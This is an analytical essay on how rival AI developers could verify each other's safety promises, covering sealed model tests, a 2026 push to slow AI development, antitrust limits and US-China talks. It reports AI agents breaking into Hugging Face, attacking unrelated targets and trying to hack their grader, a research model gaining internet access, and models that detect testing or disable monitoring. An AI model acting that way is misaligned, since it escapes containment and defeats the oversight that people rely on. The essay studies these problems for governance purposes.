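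Britain and Norway began working on an information barrier for warheads in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire them, so British officials had a legal duty to keep design information from Norwegian inspectors. In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The teams held another exercise in Britain in December 2010.

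The inspectors had managed access, meaning the host decides what they can see and how, but has to offer another way to answer a reasonable question. Escorts led them along agreed routes, and the host covered sensitive equipment. The inspectors could put seals on containers and check later that nobody had opened them, so they could follow the bomb through the building even when they could not watch the work on it.

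To check what was inside a container, the teams used a gamma-ray detector connected to electronics in a closed box. The detector recorded the full spectrum, but the box showed only a green or red light. In the 2009 exercise, the teams used the system to check for cobalt. They later developed it to identify plutonium with a mix of isotopes typical of weapons, again without displaying the measurements.

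The host had to know that the box did not store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors had to know that the host had not rigged the green light to come on for any container. Either side would have worried about a box the other had built alone, so the two countries designed it together and kept the electronics simple enough to examine.

Random selection can also help inspectors detect tampering. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 90% chance that they will take it apart. Rigging more boxes makes the inspectors more likely to use a rigged one, but also gives them more chances to find the tampering.

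However, the inspectors cannot take home the box they used, because it may still hold secret measurements. If the box stayed in the host's building overnight, they also have to be sure that nobody tampered with it. The exercises did not fully solve this problem.

A green light also cannot prove that a container holds a warhead, since a lump of the right kind of plutonium would produce the same result. Inspectors could compare each warhead with a measurement of a genuine one, but they would first have to know that the reference warhead was genuine. Even a perfect box would not show how many other warheads the host had.

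### A sealed test of an AI model

An information barrier for AI would test a model without showing the model to the reviewer or the test to the developer. It could work like this:

1. The two developers agree on a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a model tries to disable its monitoring in fewer than 1% of test tasks.
2. They both inspect the machine and its software, and disconnect it from any network.
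3. The developer under review loads its model in encrypted form. The machine records the model's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The reviewer loads the test tasks, also encrypted, so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them.
4. The machine runs the tasks, and a program that both sides have checked scores the answers.
5. The machine shows the fingerprint and the word "pass" or "fail", and then erases everything else.

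In 2025, OpenAI caught an automated grader's mistakes by rereading the answers. Nobody could do that here, so the scoring would have to be very reliable. The developers could try the grader on old models first, though it might still make mistakes on a new one.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the reviewer asks enough questions. Suppose a model scores between 0 and 100 and the reviewer may ask whether the score is above a given number. By halving the range each time, the reviewer can find the score to within one point in seven questions. A reviewer could also hide difficult programming problems among the safety tasks to make the result depend on the model's ability. The developers would have to limit the number of tests and agree on a way to check the tasks, perhaps by opening a random sample afterwards.

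Parts of this already exist. Some AI chips can encrypt a model while it runs, to hide it from the owner of the machine, and can produce a signed report of the software in use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions early proofs of concept for evaluations that keep the test data private. But in October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Anyone with those keys can fake the signed reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer would have if the machine were in its own data centre.

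A chip is also much harder to inspect than the box that Britain and Norway built, because it contains billions of transistors. Two American companies that buy the same chips from Nvidia might both trust them. They would have more reason to distrust a chip designed by a competitor, such as Google, and a Chinese developer might not trust any American chip.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a larger system for agreements between states, with two parts that are both still designs. Special-purpose devices in data centres would help verify what the chips were doing, and a separate data centre that all sides had inspected would run checks without exposing anyone's secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.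 They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

At the pace Epoch measured, the best models would gain about 70 points on its index in the five years before the system was ready. A sealed test of one model would need less equipment and could be ready sooner, but it would leave more questions unanswered.

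### Which model, and how many others?

A sealed test shows that a model with a particular fingerprint passed, but not that the developer is using that model. If the developer trains the model even a little more, the fingerprint changes and the old result no longer applies. The model can also behave differently with new instructions or tools, even though its fingerprint stays the same.

One possible solution is to record the answers that models give in ordinary use. The sealed machine could then run some of the same requests through the tested model and check whether the answers match. If the developer had used another model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But this works only if the machine can reproduce the original answers exactly and the records are complete, since the developer could otherwise leave out the other model's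 answers.

Undeclared models are the harder problem because a reviewer with a sealed machine, like the British inspectors, can check only what the host presents. A developer could still hide its strongest models, as it could under Musk's plan.

Inspectors could look for undeclared models by accounting for the computing power needed to train them. If they could account for 95% of a developer's chips, the hidden 5% would need 20 weeks for a training run that the whole stock could finish in one week. Better training methods would gradually reduce this delay. The developer might also rent chips abroad or use a partner's. Harack and colleagues write that states cannot reliably learn from outside what computations another state is running, so they would need that state's cooperation.

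### Can a machine check for alignment?

A detector can identify plutonium by its physical properties, but nobody knows of a comparable property that would show that a model is aligned. A sealed machine can check only how the model behaves on a set of tasks, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Even a genuine pass gives only limited assurance. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks. At a million tasks a day, the model could still fail about 3,000 times, and real tasks may differ from the test tasks. It is hard to see how a machine could reduce a judgement like the one METR made about Anthropic's models in October to a green or red light.

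A limit on training would be easier to turn into a yes-or-no question. Developers could ask whether the chips in a data centre had used more than an agreed amount of computing power for training in a given month. A "no" would be direct evidence of restraint and would reveal little about the models' quality, but it would not cover chips elsewhere.

### Where rivals could cooperate with least risk

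Until such machines exist, rivals could start with safety work that reveals less. Bucknall and colleagues consider which areas would suit hostile states such as the United States and China. They ask whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. The table summarises their answers.

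| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Possible, especially about hardware | Hidden flaws that let a rival fake compliance |
| **Shared protocols** | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little direct harm, but rivals may bend standards to suit themselves |
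| **Shared infrastructure** | Possible, but perhaps small | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| **Evaluations** | Unlikely directly | Possible through better ways to draw out a model's abilities | Depends on the subject | Greater if testers get special access |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas, and infrastructure and evaluations the harder ones. They do not rank the areas within each pair or compare their benefits, and a low-risk area may offer little benefit. Protocols carry little risk mainly because they record what everyone already knows, so a developer would learn little from them about whether its rival was slowing down.

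Mutual safety review usually involves testing models, which is one of the two harder areas. But the risk varies within each area. Evaluating whether a model produces false or biased answers reveals less than evaluating its ability to break into computers. Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI without the same risks as testing the models directly. METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI support this view.

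Two American developers have fewer military secrets to keep from each other than the United States and China do, but they compete for the same customers. If they used their best unreleased models to develop a verification method together, each could learn how good the other's models are at research. They could avoid this by having people do the joint work or by using released models.

A modest version of the 1988 experiment would fit these conditions. Two developers could build a sealed machine together and use it on old models that both had already tested by ordinary means. They could check the machine's results against the earlier ones, and each could try to make it leak information or give false results before trusting it with an important model.

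## The 2026 calls to slow AI development together

On 12 September 2026, the heads of three competing AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, the same month. It asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. On 9 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned over the risk of human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*.

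### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought every leading company, including his own, should act as if the incident had happened to it.

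He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause when others called for one in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time.

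His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and it announced METR's access about five weeks later. Rivals could easily check that it had kept this promise, since METR publishes its findings. But a developer can give evaluators access and still train as fast as before. The second step would have limited speed, though Amodei gave no figure or date that a rival could have held Anthropic to.

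### The replies from Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Amodei and promising evaluators with the same kind of access, with the words "we will do the same". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He qualified his support, saying that pacing did not mean stopping and warning against concentrating power over AI in a few hands (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

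Musk, who had his own plan for rivals to test each other's models, wrote only "Dario is right". Two days later President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". He had already said that slowing down would give China an advantage (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

An insincere developer loses nothing by posting friendly messages, so they should hardly change a rival's estimate of its sincerity. Altman's promise of evaluators was stronger evidence, because OpenAI would be embarrassed if none arrived.

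Amodei's motives were also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so a developer in second place has a reason to ask for different terms even if the proposal is sincere.

### OpenAI's pause in September

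OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives those dates and explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause began eight days after Altman said he agreed with Amodei. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August.

A rival would have struggled to confirm the pause from outside. It did not cover the models customers were using. It also would not have shown up in the next model's test scores, because at the pace Epoch measured, eleven days of progress amount to less than half a point on its index. Satellite images or electricity data would not have confirmed the pause either.

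Embedded evaluators could have checked OpenAI's computing records and asked staff what work they had stopped. But Reuters' sources said that in early October, after the pause had ended, OpenAI was still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, so it is unlikely that any evaluator had that kind of access during the pause. An evaluator could still examine the records later if OpenAI kept them, but a rival would have needed reliable evidence during the pause to match it.

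Even a confirmed pause would have been weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down together with others. OpenAI stopped because of a problem with its containment, and any developer worried about another break-in might have done the same, even one that planned to resume racing once it had fixed the problem. Better evidence would be a pause that a developer maintains when it has no problems of its own and a competitor is about to overtake it.

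### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of AI development more generally. He still considered stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

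Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main terms. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step if the danger to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

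Anthropic also adopted a shorter wait of its own, which it describes as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

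The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the run moved from November to January. Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

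How much do these steps slow anything down? Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting period of 60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| **Waiting period of 14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

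These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. He estimated that postponing the pretraining run would have an effect of only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is much harsher. He had compared the September proposal to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay reaching that level by at most 84 days, and by less if researchers make good use of the older model in the meantime.

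Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone but proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone. This fits an assurance problem, in which a developer would accept a long delay together with its rivals but might risk only a short one by itself. An insincere developer could take the same position, however, since a two-week wait is a small sacrifice and the longer period may never become law.

### What a rival could check

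The table shows what each promise would let a competitor verify. The last two columns are inferences from the terms of the promises.

| Promise or disclosure | What a rival can see | What an embedded evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators, by both companies** | Who the evaluators are and what they publish | Whether the company gives them what they ask for |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | OpenAI's own account | Computing records for those days |
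| **Anthropic's delay to pretraining** | Roughly when the next model comes out | The old schedule and the date the run began |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Almost nothing | Which models staff and AI agents used, and for what |

The 14-day wait would be the hardest to check, even from inside. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training is finished. The wording also covers only the days after training, so it does not clearly prevent researchers from using an unfinished version earlier. They may use the new model for safety research immediately, and some of that research could help make the next model more capable.

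A company can also drop a promise it made alone. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, notes in a public letter that the company had already removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. A rival relying on another company's voluntary pause would want advance notice of any change, because otherwise it might not find out until a stronger model appeared.

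### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure

OpenAI had meanwhile proposed a measure that could be used to set a limit on every developer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published some of the company's internal figures, although he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

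A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If it gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* tokens that actually come next, its log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity (lower means better prediction) falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

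Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance of coming next. One treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, so its log-perplexity is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The two models predict equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference if both models read the same text.

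Another problem is that developers can improve a model a great deal after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning, so a company could stay above the perplexity limit and still build more dangerous models. Pachocki mentioned other measurements, which could address this, but the companies would have to agree on what those were.

As a confidence-building measure, the disclosure required more of OpenAI than a friendly post would, because the company revealed something about its relative position without any assurance that rivals would reply in kind. But a developer that thinks it is ahead may like to show it, and rivals who learn that the race is close may hurry. Once there is an agreed limit, a sealed test could show only whether a model had crossed it, so the companies would not have to keep publishing exact scores.

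On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for proof of sufficient safeguards before progress beyond each new threshold. Both companies had now asked for thresholds but had not agreed on what to measure or where to set them.

### Does restraint require trust between the companies?

Amodei hopes to influence other companies by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

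Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race both for better safety practices and for superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

Amodei's mechanism also depends on outsiders being able to see what a company does. A job candidate can read one company's risk report and ask another why it doesn't publish one, but can't check whether Anthropic really waited 14 days. Copying a safety test also sets a rival back little, while copying a long delay may make it fall behind its competitors. Leading by example is therefore more likely to get other companies to do safety work than to slow down.

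Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that the attempt fails without trust. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter, which is dated 26 November and was updated on 1 December. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including the training delay and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes Zarkesh's complaint that it is hard to lead people by example "when you have alienated" them.

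The letter's main argument concerns motives inside Anthropic. The company justifies building the most capable models partly by saying it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh fears that this gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because their own work is harder to defend if those competitors are decent. The letter calls OpenAI's perplexity disclosure "a true olive branch". 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay, about 4,000 words long, gave the disclosure one approving sentence. Zarkesh found this dismissive.

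If Zarkesh is right, it would be harder for mutual safety review to justify restraint than the earlier examples suggest. In those examples, passing the harder review raised the chance that a rival was sincere from 50% to 75%. If motivated suspicion lowers the starting estimate to 20%, passing the same review raises it only to 43%, below the 2/3 that restraint requires. The rival would have to pass two fully independent reviews to reach 69%.

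Zarkesh's letter is from one former employee and cannot establish how Anthropic's leaders think, and distrust of OpenAI may be reasonable. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies. Amodei also declined in September to treat that incident as one company's failure. Still, Zarkesh's remedy would take little effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026), the letter urges Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

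Shared rules would reduce the need for trust but not remove it. Zarkesh expects some ambiguity even with outside evaluators, and says each company will have to believe its competitors are trying to keep to the spirit of an agreement. Under Amodei's waiting period, for instance, someone has to decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable. Zarkesh also expects each company to favour the rule that suits it best, and concedes that OpenAI may think a perplexity limit suits it best.

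A law could impose penalties, so a developer would not have to rely on its rivals' good intentions. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He also notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, even though Trump had earlier rejected pacing.

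But the government would need evidence too. Lifland supports giving it the power to block a model, but thinks disputes over those decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge a model's alignment, though they would still have to distinguish research from other work and find undeclared chips.

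### The antitrust problem

American competition law treats an exchange of safety findings differently from an agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge exchanges of information by their likely effects. Sharing information about a security flaw, for example, may help customers without affecting prices or release dates. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models would look much more like a limit on output.

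A good motive might not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that kept engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and judges could not decide that it was bad for a particular industry. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they argued in court that competition was making their models unsafe.

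On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the complaint must contain facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar statements, because competitors may act alike independently. Companies are also generally free to ask the government together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

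A developer can lawfully slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Promising to slow down if a competitor does too would solve an assurance problem, but it is legally riskier. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the truck-rental company U-Haul for inviting a competitor to raise prices, although it did not allege that the competitor had accepted. An offer to slow down for safety differs from an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer would still advise a chief executive against making one on social media.

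Amodei had acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reports that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because companies can probably share test methods and incident reports under existing law, as they already do through the Frontier Model Forum. But they would be unwise to agree to limit the pace of AI development without legal protection.

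Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structuring the safety talks properly until Washington takes the lead. Under an exemption, companies allowed to discuss delays for safety could also use the talks to protect their profits. Requiring a government official to attend and publishing any agreement would reduce that risk.

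The Banks–Schiff bill would protect only the sharing of certain information, not agreements on the pace of development. A joint slowdown would probably need a further exemption or a law that set the pace itself.

The legal risk of mutual safety review depends on what developers share. A report on a released model's weaknesses carries little risk. Lawyers would be more reluctant to let developers share the date of their next training run or the abilities of an unreleased model, because that information could help competitors coordinate their plans. Those facts also best show whether a developer is holding back. Having a third party collect them would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

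### The dialogue with China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

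In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. If a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese company, American officials could use the channel to explain that the agents had acted without orders. This might prevent China from mistaking an accident for an attack by the American government.

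The channel carries only what one side chooses to report, and the other side has to be willing to listen. The Chinese military was unwilling to do so during the balloon crisis. Neither the channel nor the dialogue lets either government see the other's unreleased models or training runs, so an American official told that a Chinese developer had paused would still need another way to check.
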